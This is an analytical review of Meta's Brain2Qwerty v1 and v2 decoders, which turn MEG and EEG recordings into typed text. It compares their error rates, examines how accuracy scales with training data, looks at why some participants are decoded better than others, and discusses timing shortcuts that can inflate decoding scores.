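Lévy and colleagues recruited 35 right-handed native Spanish speakers, about 32 years old on average. To qualify, volunteers had to hear words and type them with at least 80 percent accuracy on a keyboard hidden under a cardboard box. Twenty people did EEG sessions and 20 did MEG sessions, including five who did both. Metal interference spoiled one person's MEG recording, so the MEG analysis included 19 people.

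In each trial, a sentence of five to eight words appeared on a screen in capitals, one word at a time, for about half a second per word. After a 1.5-second pause, the volunteer typed it from memory, without accents or corrections. No letters appeared during typing. A small square in the middle of the screen turned slightly at every key press, which kept the volunteers' eyes in one place. Dolan explains that eye movements from reading could otherwise have contaminated the brain signals.

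MEG sessions averaged 0.93 hours, but the total was about 21.5 hours, more than 19 sessions would add up to. The total is higher because two people took part twice and one took part three times, according to the description of BCBL's dataset. That makes 23 usable recordings, or 21.4 hours at 0.93 hours each.

The MEG volunteers typed for roughly eight hours of what the preprint calls "21.5 hours of typing". They typed about 5,100 sentences at an average of 5.7 seconds each, and spent the rest of the time reading, waiting and taking breaks. The typing speed of 152 characters a minute also seems to be an average over whole sessions, because 193,000 characters in 21.5 hours comes to 150 a minute. An average sentence had 38 characters, so the volunteers' speed while typing was closer to 400 a minute.

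The earlier estimate of v2's sentence length treated 152 characters a minute as pure typing speed, but it still holds without that assumption. Participants in both studies got through about one sentence every 15 seconds, including the time for presenting it. If the v2 trials had pauses similar to v1's, their sentences were probably about as long as v1's, which averaged six words.

The v1 decoder cut the recording into half-second pieces, each running from 0.2 seconds before a key press to 0.3 seconds after it. A convolutional network, with one layer adapted to each participant, made a first guess at every key. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then revised the guesses by looking at the whole sentence, and an n-gram model corrected the spelling. One volunteer typed "las teorias reducen los numeros" (the theories reduce the numbers), and the three stages produced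 this:

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network alone | LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS |
| With transformer | LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS |
| With transformer and n-gram model | LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS |

The transformer's version had five wrong letters, and the n-gram model fixed all five. This sentence was among the best decoded, so typical results were worse.

The sentences were also similar to one another. All six examples that Lévy and colleagues print follow the pattern article, noun, verb, article, noun, though two add "of the" and another noun. Two of the five words in the basic pattern are "el", "la", "los" or "las", which a decoder can learn to expect in those places. The preprint also mentions "the 128 unique sentences in the protocol", which suggests that every session drew on the same set. If so, the volunteers typed each sentence about 40 times between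 them.

The researchers used 80 percent of the 128 distinct sentences for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for the final test. No test sentence occurred in training, even as typed by someone else. But the test covered many recordings of only about 13 sentences, so the result could depend noticeably on which sentences they were.

### Two sets of scores for v1

The preprint of February 2025 and the *Nature Neuroscience* paper of June 2026 give different character error rates, in percent:

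| | Preprint | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, average | 32 | 29 |
| MEG, best participant | 19 | 18 |
| MEG, weakest participant | 45 | 47 |
| EEG, average | 67 | 65 |

In the preprint, every MEG participant had a lower error rate than the best EEG participant, whose error rate was 61 percent.

Neither Dolan nor i-SCOOP explains why the scores changed. New recordings are an unlikely cause, since both versions of the paper give the same totals of 193,000 characters for MEG and 146,000 for EEG. But the team seems to have retrained the decoder. The preprint gives a training time of 12 hours, while i-SCOOP, whose other v1 figures match the journal paper, gives 18 hours on a different graphics processor.

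A comparison with EEGNet, a small standard network for brain signals, suggests that the retrained decoder was better. In the preprint, EEGNet made 2.25 times as many character errors as Brain2Qwerty with MEG, an error rate of 72 percent (2.25 × 32). Levy and colleagues give a factor of 2.5 in the journal paper, which again comes to about 72 percent (2.5 × 29). Easier test sentences should have improved EEGNet's results too, but this isn't conclusive, because a decoder that gets 72 percent of characters wrong may not benefit much from them. The weakest participant's error rate also rose by two points after the retraining.

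The journal figures are better for comparisons with v2 because they are newer and peer-reviewed. Articles that give 32, 67 and 19 percent are quoting the preprint correctly.

The preprint contains no word error rate, and Dolan and i-SCOOP report only character error rates from the journal paper. Some articles on v2 nevertheless compare the two systems by words. Tom's Hardware gives 48 percent word accuracy for v1's best participant. InfoQ doesn't give a word error rate for v1 but writes that v2's is "nearly twice as good", which would put v1's average between 70 and 80 percent.

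Such a number is possible, but it can't be confirmed from the character error rate alone. The Spanish words averaged about five and a half letters. If each letter independently had a 29 percent chance of being wrong, about 85 percent of words would contain an error. v2's encoder with an n-gram model gets 26 percent of characters and 43 percent of words wrong. If v1's errors were similarly concentrated in the same words, its word error rate would be about 48 percent. The true value could lie anywhere between these two estimates, and anyone with the public v1 recordings and code could calculate it.

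### Which comparisons work

The two studies differ in nearly everything that affects an error rate:

| | v1 (MEG part) | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Spanish | English |
| People | 19 | 9 |
| Presentation | Read on a screen, word by word | Heard |
| Sentences typed | About 5,100 | About 22,000 |
| Variety | Apparently 128 different sentences | Far more varied |
| Recording per person | About 0.93 hours per session | 10 hours |
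| Total recording | About 21.5 hours | About 90 hours |
| Key-press times | Required | Not used |
| Text correction | n-gram model | Fine-tuned language model |
| Main measure | Character error rate | Word error rate |
| Average error | 29 percent of characters | 39 percent of words |
| Best participant's error | 18 percent of characters | 22 percent of words |

The 80 percent reported for v1 is the share of characters decoded correctly, while v2's 78 percent is the share of words. In 2025, Meta wrote that v1 decodes "up to 80% of the characters", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Meta might've done something useful, pioneering an AI model that can interpret*. The headline of The Decoder's *Meta AI reconstructs typed sentences from brain activity with 80% accuracy* doesn't specify that the figure refers to characters. If 80 percent of letters are right and the errors are independent, only 33 percent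 of five-letter words are completely right (0.8 to the fifth power). Getting 78 percent of words right is therefore a much better result, even allowing for errors that cluster.

The two "best" scores also come from groups of 19 and nine people, which favours v1.

*Text Without Typing* gives v1's word error rate as 43 percent, but that figure comes from v2's own encoder and recordings, so it cannot replace a score from v1 itself.

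The only measure available for both systems is the average character error rate, which is 29 percent for v1. Version 2 is slightly worse at 31 percent, but slightly better at 26 percent when it corrects the text with an n-gram model, the setup most like v1.

v2 had a harder task than v1 because it had to find the characters in the signal without key-press times, and it could leave some out or add others. Key-press times helped v1 mainly by dividing up the signal, not by revealing which letters were typed. When *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) replaced v1's brain recordings with artificial signals that kept the timing, character accuracy fell from 34.9 to 6.8 percent.

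The v2 sentences were also harder. Lévy and colleagues put v1's vocabulary at roughly 372 different words, and the v1 network got 68 percent of characters wrong in words that were not in its training sentences. A decoder for 22,000 varied English sentences has to handle unfamiliar words more often. Matching v1's character error rate under these conditions is progress, but nobody has measured how much, because no published study has tested both systems on the same task.

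### How accuracy grows with training data

Zhang and colleagues trained v2's encoder on different amounts of data. According to *Text Without Typing*, the encoder got roughly 50 percent of characters wrong with 20 hours of recordings and roughly 25 percent with 90 hours, and it was still improving when they had used all the data.

The abstract by Zhang and colleagues describes the relationship as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data improves accuracy by the same number of points. From 20 to 90 hours is 2.17 doublings, since log₂(90/20) = 2.17. The gain per doubling is therefore 25/2.17, or about 11.5 points, and the error rate after h hours is

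CER = 50 − 11.5 × log₂(h/20)

Both error rates are approximate. The Decoder reports an error rate of 28 percent for the encoder trained on all the data, which would lower the gain to about ten points per doubling.

When each doubling of recording time brings the same gain, every further point of improvement takes more recording time than the last. Going from 20 to 40 hours takes 20 more hours in the scanner, but going from 90 to 180 hours takes 90 more, as much as the whole v2 study, for about the same improvement.

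The line also can't continue for long. It reaches zero errors at about 405 hours, or 45 hours for each of nine people, and beyond that it predicts a negative error rate. The real curve has to flatten before then, and two points can't determine where. For example, the same two points also fit a power law, in which the error rate halves every time the data grows 4.5-fold. This never reaches zero:

CER = 25 × (h/90)^−0.46

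The next table compares the two formulas. The first two rows and the 90-hour row are within the range the researchers tested, and the other rows are extrapolations.

| Hours of recording | Log-linear | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 40 | 38 percent | 36 percent |
| 90 | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 180 | 13 percent | 18 percent |
| 360 | 2 percent | 13 percent |
| 720 | Below zero | 10 percent |

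The curves are two points apart at 40 hours, a difference that noise could easily hide in an experiment with nine people, and 11 points apart at 360 hours. To reach a character error rate of 2 percent, the encoder would need about 360 hours of recordings if the first formula holds, which one large study could collect. If the second holds, it would need more than 20,000 hours, which no laboratory could collect with today's scanners.

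The lack of a plateau means only that 90 hours of data weren't enough to find the limit. Meta concludes in its announcement that "data scaling alone" could further narrow the gap with surgical implants. The paper's abstract says only that more data could partly bridge it. The measurements suggest that doubling the data again would improve accuracy further, but they don't show whether the gap would ever close.

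Noise is another reason to expect the curve to flatten. More training data helps a decoder learn which patterns to look for, but it doesn't make the recording of a new sentence less noisy. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, a study of people reading and listening, also found that accuracy rose steadily with the amount of data. It still names noise as the main limit, because accuracy rose quickly when the researchers averaged several responses to the same word. Someone typing a message produces each word only once, so the decoder has no repeated responses to average.

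The volunteers' typing errors may also limit accuracy. In v1, about 4 percent of keystrokes were errors. If v2's volunteers made errors at a similar rate, even an encoder that identified every key press correctly would produce text that differed from the intended sentence by a few percent of characters, and the language model would have to correct those errors.

### More hours or more people

Researchers can increase the recordings from 20 to 90 hours by recording the same people for longer or by recording more people. If hours per person matter most, each new user might have to spend days in a scanner. If other people's recordings work just as well, a large shared collection could spare new users most of that time.

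*Text Without Typing* gives only the total hours, so it doesn't show whether the v2 experiment varied the number of participants or the amount of data from each. In the corresponding v1 experiment, Lévy and colleagues retrained the decoder on random samples of the whole training set. Each sample would normally have included all the participants, with less data from each. The error rate fell steadily as the samples grew (a correlation of −0.93), but that result covers less than an hour of recording for most participants.

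Another v2 result is weak evidence that the training-size experiment may have increased the hours of recordings for each person. For the median volunteer, training on that person's ten hours alone gave a word error rate of 66.5 percent, and training on all nine people's recordings gave 47.8 percent. Adding the other eight people multiplied the data by nine, or a little over three doublings, so the gain was about six points per doubling. Even if each point of word error corresponds to a full point of character error, this is only about half the 11.5 points in the training-size experiment. The evidence is weak because one figure comes from the full system and the other from the encoder.

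Research on word decoding supports this. *MEG-XL* (2026), a paper on training MEG decoders with less data, notes that earlier systems needed tens of hours of recordings from each person for reasonable accuracy, and that hours per person mattered more than total hours. Those systems decoded words that people perceived, so the relative importance of the two may differ for typing, where everyone uses the same keyboard layout and roughly the same finger movements.

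### Whether more data explains the progress

InfoQ quotes Tory Green, co-founder of the computing company io.net, as saying that nearly all of v2's improvement over v1 comes from having ten times as much training data rather than a better design. i-SCOOP similarly writes that data collection, not a basic limit of the signal, is holding progress back.

The factor of ten applies to recording time per person, not to the total amount of training data. In total, v2 used 4.2 times as many hours of recordings and 4.3 times as many sentences as v1, from about half as many people. The per-person figure is more relevant if hours per person matter most.

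The training-size experiment gives Green's view considerable support. Increasing the training data from 20 to 90 hours halved the character error rate with the same encoder design. No design change that Zhang and colleagues tested on the v2 recordings reduced errors nearly as much. Replacing the n-gram model with the language model, for instance, lowered the word error rate from 43 to 39 percent. With the n-gram model, v2 makes about 1.65 points of word error for each point of character error, so doubling the data, which lowers character error by 11.5 points, might lower word error by about 19 points. At that rate, about 14 more hours of recording would have achieved the same four-point reduction as the language model. This rough estimate assumes that improvements in the encoder carry over fully to the corrected text.

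With similar amounts of training data, v2's encoder was less accurate than v1's network. Before the n-gram correction, v1's network had a character error rate of about 39 percent (the preprint gives 38 percent for correctly typed characters and 65 percent for the few mistyped ones). It was trained on about 17 hours of data, 80 percent of the total. At 20 hours, v2's encoder still had an error rate of roughly 50 percent, and by the log-linear formula it needed about 39 hours to match v1. The encoder had a harder task and needed more data to do it, which fits The Decoder's report that the researchers credit the larger and more varied dataset with making that task possible.

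More data alone couldn't have produced v2, because v1 needed the time of every key press no matter how many hours of recordings it had. Removing that requirement took a different training method and an encoder that works on a continuous signal. This change doesn't lower the error rate and may well raise it, so comparing scores doesn't show its benefit, but a decoder for people who can't press keys depends on it.

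The network's design also had a large effect in v1. On the same MEG recordings, EEGNet got about 72 percent of characters wrong and Brain2Qwerty 32 percent. Some of that 40-point gap may exist because EEGNet lacked the layer adapted to each participant. Still, the result is strong evidence that accuracy depends on more than the recordings. A poor network might have improved much less with the 90 hours.

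Separating the two causes would require training each decoder on each set of recordings, which would give four results. Only two are available, those for each decoder on its own data. Other laboratories could add a third by training v2 on BCBL's public recordings, although it would probably do badly with only about an hour per person. The fourth, v1 trained on the v2 recordings, would be the most informative because it would show how accurate the old design could be with ten hours per person. It requires the v2 data and the key-press times, which the researchers may have, since their volunteers typed on a real keyboard.

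## Why some participants are decoded better than others

All nine v2 volunteers did the same typing task for about ten hours, apparently in the same kind of scanner, and Brain2Qwerty v2 used the same language model for all of them. Neither recording time nor the language model can explain why the best participant's word error rate was 17 points below the average. The difference must come from the volunteers or their recordings. The volunteers may have differed in how they typed, how strong their brain signals were, how well they fitted the scanner, or how still they kept.

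Neither the abstract by Zhang and colleagues nor Meta's announcement mentions a test of any of these causes, and The Decoder lists the differences between participants among the study's open questions. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* notes that the leading brain-implant decoders each had a single user, so implant research is little help in explaining these differences. Most of the evidence comes from v2 experiments designed for other purposes and from the v1 study, which examined the decoder's errors in detail.

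### Training on one person or on all nine

Adding other people's recordings to the training data has the largest measured effect on v2's individual scores. *Text Without Typing* gives a median word error rate of 66.5 percent for training on one person at a time and 47.8 percent for training on all nine together (pooled training). In a seven-word sentence, that is about 4.7 errors with individual training and 3.3 with pooled training.

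Each median is the fifth-best of nine scores, and a different person may have come fifth each time, so the 18.7-point difference may not be any one volunteer's gain. The newsletter gives no figures for individuals, but it describes the results of individual training as "significantly worse". If that refers to the Wilcoxon test, which the v1 team used to compare decoders on the same people, at most two of the nine can have done worse with pooled training, and only by small amounts compared with what most of the others gained.

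Pooling data from several people doesn't always help this much. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) reports that differences between people seemed to lower the accuracy of pooled decoders, especially when the pool was small, and that adding more EEG participants brought no clear benefit. *Scaling subjects in cross-modal alignment* (2026) disputes the pessimistic reading of that result. In its experiments on decoding videos from EEG, accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the number of people doubled, but below about 50 people the rise was too small for a study of that size to detect. In version 2, pooling brought a large benefit with only nine people. Typing may suit pooling better than vision does, since everyone makes similar finger movements on the same keyboard, but no one has compared the two directly.

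Pooling also gives the decoder nine times as many English sentences, from which it can learn spellings and common words. To measure how much of the gain comes from this extra text rather than from the extra brain recordings, researchers could train the system on one person's recordings plus only the text of the other eight people's sentences. None of the published accounts mentions such a test.

Unless the extra text explains the whole gain from pooling, the participants' brain signals must be similar enough for a decoder to learn from one person how to decode another. Participants may then differ mainly in how clearly the shared patterns stand out from the noise. The nine individual gains would help to check this. If the weakest participants gained the least, noise probably limits them, but if they gained the most, they mainly lacked training data.

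### The median participant

A median error rate of 47.8 percent is hard to reconcile with an average of 39 percent. Nine error rates that average 39 percent add up to 351. The median participant and the four who did worse each have an error rate of at least 47.8 percent, for a total of at least 239. That leaves at most 112 for the four best participants, an average of at most 28 percent. Since the best participant has an error rate of 22 percent, the other three average at most 30 percent.

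The five weaker participants must also be close to the median. Nobody did better than 22 percent, so the four best scores add up to at least 88, and the other five average at most 52.6 percent. One possible set of scores is 22, 29, 30, 31 and five scores of 47.8. Their standard deviation is about 11 points, the same as the estimate from the best-of-nine calculation. But these scores would be unusually lopsided, because their mean and median would be about four-fifths of a standard deviation apart, and the two can never differ by more than one.

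If all three figures describe the same system, the volunteers fall roughly into two groups, one with about a quarter of words wrong and the other with about half. The split might come from something people either do or don't do, such as touch typing, but nine scores could also split this way by chance.

The median and the mean may instead come from different versions of the decoder. The next table lists each version with a known mean and shows what would have to be true for its median to be 47.8 percent.

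| Decoder | Average word error rate | Distance from the median | Required scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full v2 system | 39 percent | 8.8 points | Four best average at most 28 percent |
| Encoder with n-gram model | 43 percent | 4.8 points | Four best average at most 37 percent |
| Encoder alone | 55 percent | 7.2 points | Four weakest average at least 64 percent |

The n-gram version requires the least lopsided scores. *Text Without Typing* attributes the 47.8 percent to the researchers' "combined method", which could mean the full system or just the combining of participants. The same article presents the n-gram result as v1's, so its labels aren't reliable. The 39 percent could also be an average over all test sentences, which would give participants with more test sentences more weight. If those participants were also the easiest to decode, the average would be lower than the mean of the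 nine individual scores.

The error rate a typical volunteer could expect depends on which version of the system the 47.8 percent median describes. If it describes the full system, that system got at least 47.8 percent of words wrong for most of the nine participants, and the 39 percent average understates their error rates. If it describes a weaker version, the full system's median could be close to 39 percent.

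### Removing half the sensors

Zhang and colleagues also tested v2 with fewer sensors, and it performed almost as well with half of them, The Decoder reports. The researchers were interested in portable scanners, but the result is also relevant to differences between people.

The v1 scanner had 306 sensors at 102 places around the head. If v2's scanner was similar, half of its sensors would be 153. Neighbouring sensors pick up much the same magnetic field, so losing some of them removes little information. A few faulty sensors, or poor coverage of one part of the head, are therefore unlikely to explain why someone scored badly.

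The test also suggests that much of the noise reaches many sensors at once, as background activity from the rest of the brain would. If each sensor added its own independent noise, averaging over half as many would raise the noise by a factor of √2, or 41 percent, and accuracy should drop noticeably, but it hardly did. However, the researchers may have kept the sensors nearest the motor cortex, which would make the small loss less surprising. The Decoder doesn't report which half they removed, or whether the weakest participants lost more accuracy than the others.

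### What v1's errors reveal about the signal

The personal traits that could affect decoding depend on what the decoder picks up, and the v1 study has the most detailed evidence on this. Lévy and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each volunteer to tell left-hand from right-hand key presses. With MEG, accuracy peaked at 74 percent 40 milliseconds after the press, when the finger was already moving.

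The closer two keys were on the keyboard, the more often the full network confused them (correlation strength 0.73). The researchers also had a program group the keys by the network's internal description of each one, without giving the program any labels. With two groups, it separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand keys. With ten, the groups still followed the keyboard layout. The network had mainly learned where the fingers were, so its wrong guesses were often close to the right key.

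The number of examples mattered too. Frequent letters were easier to decode (a correlation of 0.85), and so were frequent words. Articles such as "el" and "las" had a character error rate of 17 percent, while the letters "z", "k" and "w" were decoded no better than chance. "W" made up 0.05 percent of the characters, so the volunteers typed it about 100 times across all the MEG recordings. The amount each person typed might explain the differences between people, but rare letters can't, because every volunteer typed sentences from the same set.

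Mistyped letters were harder to decode. For the part of the network that uses data from only one key press at a time, the error rate was 52 percent for correctly typed letters and 71 percent for mistyped ones. Lévy and colleagues conclude that decoding suffers when someone moves inaccurately. But some of the gap may come from the scoring. Unless they state otherwise, their analyses treat the letter the volunteer should have typed as the right answer, so a decoder that correctly detected a finger going to the wrong key would be marked wrong.

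In *From Thought to Action*, a companion study of the same recordings, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) found that the brain prepares a word in stages. Information about the context appears first, followed by information about the word, then its syllables and finally its letters. A letter was detectable in the brain activity from 0.48 seconds before the key press until 0.64 seconds after the release, although the press lasted only about 0.1 seconds.

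Since the v1 volunteers pressed a key roughly every 0.15 seconds, the signals of neighbouring letters overlapped, and up to five successive letters could be detected at once. They remained distinguishable because the pattern for each letter kept changing, so a letter that someone had just typed looked different from the same letter when they were about to type it. A classifier trained on the pattern at the moment of the key press worked for only about 0.28 seconds, while information about the letter lasted 1.1 seconds.

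These findings suggest that several traits could make a person easier to decode, most directly a strong motor signal and distinct patterns for neighbouring fingers. Using the same finger for the same key every time and typing at a steady pace should also help, because a decoder can then learn the order and timing of the overlapping patterns. But neither v1 study reports testing whether people with these traits were decoded better.

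### Strength of the motor signal

The v1 results do contain a measure of how much the motor signal varies. Lévy and colleagues give the accuracy of the left-or-right classifier as 74 percent with a standard error across participants of 1.3 points. For 19 people, that corresponds to a standard deviation of

1.3 × √19 = 5.7 points

About two-thirds of the volunteers would therefore have accuracies between 68 and 80 percent. Each volunteer typed about 10,000 characters on average, so chance should change these accuracies by only about one percentage point.

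The companion study shows a similar spread for letters. Its classifiers beat chance by an average of 8.1 points on the first letter of a word, with a standard error of 0.6 points, which implies a standard deviation of 2.6 points, about a third of the average. In both studies, the researchers trained these simple classifiers on each person separately and used no language model, so people's motor signals differ in how easy they are to decode even without pooling or text correction.

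The preprint doesn't show whether the same people are also decoded best by the full decoder, though that would be unsurprising. Researchers could investigate this with the public v1 recordings. According to BCBL's description, each recording comes with a "tapping localizer", a short test in which the volunteer taps their fingers. Researchers could compare the size of each person's response to tapping with that person's error rate.

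With 19 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With the nine in the v2 study, the threshold rises to about 0.67, so that study could detect only a very strong relationship. Testing many traits also makes false alarms more likely. If six unrelated traits all had no effect, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one looked significant.

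The EEG results also suggest that signal quality matters. In the preprint, character error rates ranged from 61 to 71 percent across EEG participants, a spread of 10 points, compared with 26 points across MEG participants. When everyone's signal is poor, a person with a slightly better one gains little. Better scanners could therefore widen the differences between people before narrowing them.

### Head position, movement and metal

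A signal that looks weak to the sensors may have been strong inside the head. The magnetic field of a small current falls off with roughly the square of the distance. If the nearest sensor is 5 centimetres from the active patch of motor cortex in one person and 6 centimetres in another, the second person's signal is

(5/6)² = 0.69

times as strong. A conventional MEG helmet is rigid, so a small head leaves a wider gap than a large one.

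The loss may matter less than this suggests, because the brain's background activity also weakens with distance. If that activity is the main source of noise, as the test with half the sensors suggests, the signal and the noise weaken together. Distance would still blur the differences between neighbouring fingers. Sensors directly on the scalp would reduce this problem for everyone. Neither v1 paper compares head size or distance with accuracy.

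Head movement is another plausible cause. When someone moves a centimetre, each sensor measures a slightly different part of the field, and the patterns the decoder learned at the old position fit less well. In the companion study, Zhang and colleagues measured head position with five small coils, but only at the start of each session, so they did not record movement during typing. BCBL also has videos of head position. It left these out of the public dataset, along with brain scans and session videos, to protect the volunteers' privacy. The v1 team could therefore check movement and distance more thoroughly than outside researchers can.

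Other studies mention the same causes without testing them. *MindAlign* (2026) describes a decoder for silent speech that uses functional MRI, a scan that tracks blood flow in the brain. Its five participants scored between 0.72 and 0.78 on a scale of similarity in meaning, with the same network design. The paper attributes the differences to signal quality, including head motion and anatomy, and to how faithfully people followed the instructions. Following instructions is less of a concern for typing, where a keyboard records every key press, than for silent speech, where nobody can check whether a volunteer imagined the sentence.

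Metal is the only cause with a clear effect, and only in one extreme case. A v1 volunteer's MEG recording was unusable, which BCBL's description attributes to a metallic implant. Smaller pieces of metal, such as dental work, can also create magnetic disturbances when the head or jaw moves, which might weaken a recording without making it unusable. It is not known whether any v2 volunteer had this problem.

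### Typing speed and consistency

Fast typing could make decoding harder or easier. Slower typists leave more time between letters, so fewer of the letters' brain signals overlap. At 0.3 seconds per key instead of 0.15, signals from about half as many letters would be present at once. But fast typists tend to have practised more, and practised movements are more alike each time, which could make them easier to decode. The v1 preprint gives an average typing speed but doesn't compare speed with decoding accuracy.

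Timing alone can help some decoders. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, a decoder identified heard words with 22.0 percent accuracy from artificial signals that kept only the words' timing, nearly matching its 22.3 percent with real MEG. But that decoder received the start time of every word, while v2 receives no key-press times, so a distinctive typing rhythm is unlikely to explain by itself why some participants are decoded better. Rhythm could still help indirectly, because v2 has to find the boundaries between letters on its own, and evenly spaced key presses might make them easier to find.

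Typing mistakes probably varied a lot between participants. On average, 3.6 percent of keystrokes were mistakes, plus or minus 0.7, according to the preprint. If 0.7 is the standard error across 35 participants, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can make fewer than zero mistakes, a few people would have made a large share of them.

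Even so, the mistakes themselves have only a small effect on the error rate. Before text correction, v1 got 38 percent of correctly typed letters wrong and 65 percent of mistyped ones. For someone who mistypes 1 percent of letters, the combined rate is

0.99 × 38 + 0.01 × 65 = 38 percent

For someone who mistypes 20 percent, about the most the selection test allowed, it is 43 percent. That five-point difference is small compared with the 26-point gap between v1's best and weakest MEG participants. Mistakes may still be a sign of something more important, such as irregular movements that make all of a person's letters harder to decode.

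Some typing mistakes follow a pattern. One volunteer typed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis" instead of "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks). All ten wrong letters are on the right-hand side of the keyboard, one key to the left of the correct letter, so the right hand had probably shifted. The decoder still got the whole sentence right. The fingers had made nearly the usual movements, and the n-gram model could help with the spelling. The researchers discarded sentences with more than ten mistakes, so this one was at the limit.

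Using the same finger for each key may matter more than typing accurately. A touch typist presses "r" with the same finger every time, while a self-taught typist might use one of two, depending on the previous letter. The decoder would then have to learn two movements for the same letter from the same number of examples. The v1 selection test checked that volunteers could type without seeing the keyboard, but not that they always used the same finger for each key. BCBL's public files record the keys and their timing but not the fingers, so checking this would require the session videos.

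### Number of usable sentences

Participants recorded for the same amount of time can produce different amounts of training data. Fast typists finish more sentences in ten hours, and sentences with too many mistakes may be unusable. In v1, mistakes had little effect on the amount of data, because the researchers discarded fewer than 5 percent of sentences.

The effect of speed is also limited because typing takes up only part of each trial, about 5.7 of 15 seconds in v1. Suppose one v2 volunteer types a sentence in 3.8 seconds and another in 7.6, and both spend 9.3 seconds listening and waiting. Their trials would last 13.1 and 16.9 seconds, so the faster typist would complete 29 percent more sentences in the same time, or 0.37 of a doubling. By the earlier estimates, each doubling of data lowers word error by about 6 to 19 points, so the extra sentences would lower it by 2 to 7 points. Speed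 could explain part of the best participant's lead, but not most of it unless typing speeds were extremely different.

In v1 the amount of data per participant varied more, because the three MEG volunteers who came back supplied two or three times as much as the others. If they were also among the best decoded, that would suggest that the amount of data helps explain the differences in accuracy, but the preprint doesn't identify the best decoded participants.

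### Stable differences and differences between visits

A participant's score may reflect a lasting trait or just a good day. In the v1 preprint, the best and weakest MEG participants differed by 26 points, while the standard error of each person's score across sentences was only about one point, so luck with the test sentences was not the main reason for the spread. But most volunteers came only once, so a lasting difference between two people can't be distinguished from a difference between their visits, such as one of them being tired or sitting awkwardly in the helmet.

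Repeat visits can separate the two. A simple model treats the score from each visit as a sum:

score = group average + person effect + visit effect

The person effect is the same at every visit, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one of a person's scores from another. The variance of the visit effect is half the average squared difference between two visits by the same person. Subtracting it from the variance of single-visit scores across the whole group leaves the variance that comes from people. The share of the total that comes from people is called the reliability:

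reliability = person variance / (person variance + visit variance)

Suppose one person has error rates of 25 and 29 percent on two visits, and another has 38 and 34 percent. Each person's two scores differ by four points, so the visit variance is 16/2 = 8, a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If single-visit scores across the group have a standard deviation of 7 points, their variance is 49. Subtracting the visit variance leaves a person variance of 41. The reliability is 41/49, so lasting differences between people would account for 84 percent of the variance in single-visit scores in this invented example.

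The real v1 data would give a much less certain answer, because two people made two visits and one made three, which gives only four independent comparisons. With so few, the 95 percent confidence interval for the visit effect's standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, or from 1.7 to 8 points in the example. The upper end is larger than the 7-point spread of the whole group, so the data couldn't rule out that all the differences came from the visits.

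Sessions within a visit offer more data. In the companion study, each volunteer did two to six sessions of 128 sentences, which would be consistent with two sessions per visit and six for the person who came three times. Comparing the two sessions of a visit for all 19 people would show how much scores drift within an hour or so, for instance because of tiredness or head movement, but not how much they change from day to day. Volunteers also appear to have typed the same 128 sentences in each session, so practice could make later scores better or worse for reasons unrelated to the recording.

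No study appears to have used the repeat recordings in either way. Lévy and colleagues' program merges each person's visits under a single label, which is sensible for training but means the scores don't show differences between visits. Another laboratory could separate the visits when it calculates the scores, since BCBL lists which labels belong to the same person.

Five v1 volunteers took part in both EEG and MEG sessions. If the same people were easy to decode with both methods, the cause would more likely be their typing or brain activity than the fit of the MEG helmet. However, five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and BCBL's description doesn't include the labels needed to match their EEG and MEG recordings.

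The v2 recordings would be far better suited to this question. Each volunteer was recorded for ten hours, probably over several visits. With ten visits per person, nine people would provide 81 independent comparisons instead of four. Averaging over ten visits would also divide the standard deviation of the visit effect by √10, reducing it from, say, 3 points to about one, far less than the best participant's 17-point lead. If the test sentences came from many different visits, that lead probably reflects something that stayed the same across visits, though this could as easily be head size as typing style.

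## Tests of whether the text comes from brain activity

A decoder's error rate measures how closely its output matches the correct sentence, but not where the decoder got its information. The input may reveal when each word began or how long the sentence was. A language model may fill in a common sentence, or the training data may have included a nearly identical one. In a typing study, the sensors could also pick up magnetic signals from the moving hands.

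Researchers can test whether the text comes from brain activity by removing the brain signal and measuring how much accuracy remains. The most thorough published tests of this kind examined v1 and decoders of heard speech, so the evidence for v2 is mostly indirect.

### Timing clues in overlapping windows

Decoders that identify the words a person hears provide the clearest example of a timing clue. The method in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word, and a network predicts all the words of a sentence together. Most words are much shorter than that, so the windows overlap. Jayalath and Parker Jones calculate in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* that neighbouring windows share 91 percent of their data on average.

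Suppose one word starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.2. A spike in the recording at 11.0 seconds appears 1.0 seconds into the first window and 0.8 seconds into the second. The network can line up the two copies to infer that the words started 0.2 seconds apart, even if the spike is pure noise. This interval has a correlation of 0.90 with the length of the spoken word. Since "the" is usually much shorter than "because", the network can narrow down the word without using any brain activity.

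To measure the effect, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained the same decoder on synthetic signals made of random pulses unrelated to the words, but they cut the windows at the true word starts. The decoder had to choose among the 50 most frequent words, so chance was 2 percent.

| Input | Word accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, words decoded together | 22.3 percent |
| Synthetic signal with overlapping windows | 22.0 percent |
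| Only the intervals between words | 22.9 percent |
| Real MEG, each word decoded separately | 9.5 percent |
| Synthetic signal without overlap | 5.8 percent |

The synthetic signal did almost as well as real MEG, and the intervals alone did slightly better than both. The synthetic signal also matched MEG for 32 other listeners and in two other datasets. The 9.5 percent for separate words is well above chance, so the recordings contain information about words, but much less than one would infer from the 22.3 percent.

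v1 could have had a similar problem, because its half-second windows also overlapped. With a key press about every 0.15 seconds, neighbouring windows shared roughly 70 percent of their data and revealed the typing rhythm. Rhythm might help a decoder if people pause before a new word or type double letters quickly. It can also give away mistakes, since Lévy and colleagues found that the intervals around a mistyped letter were about twice as long as around a correct one.

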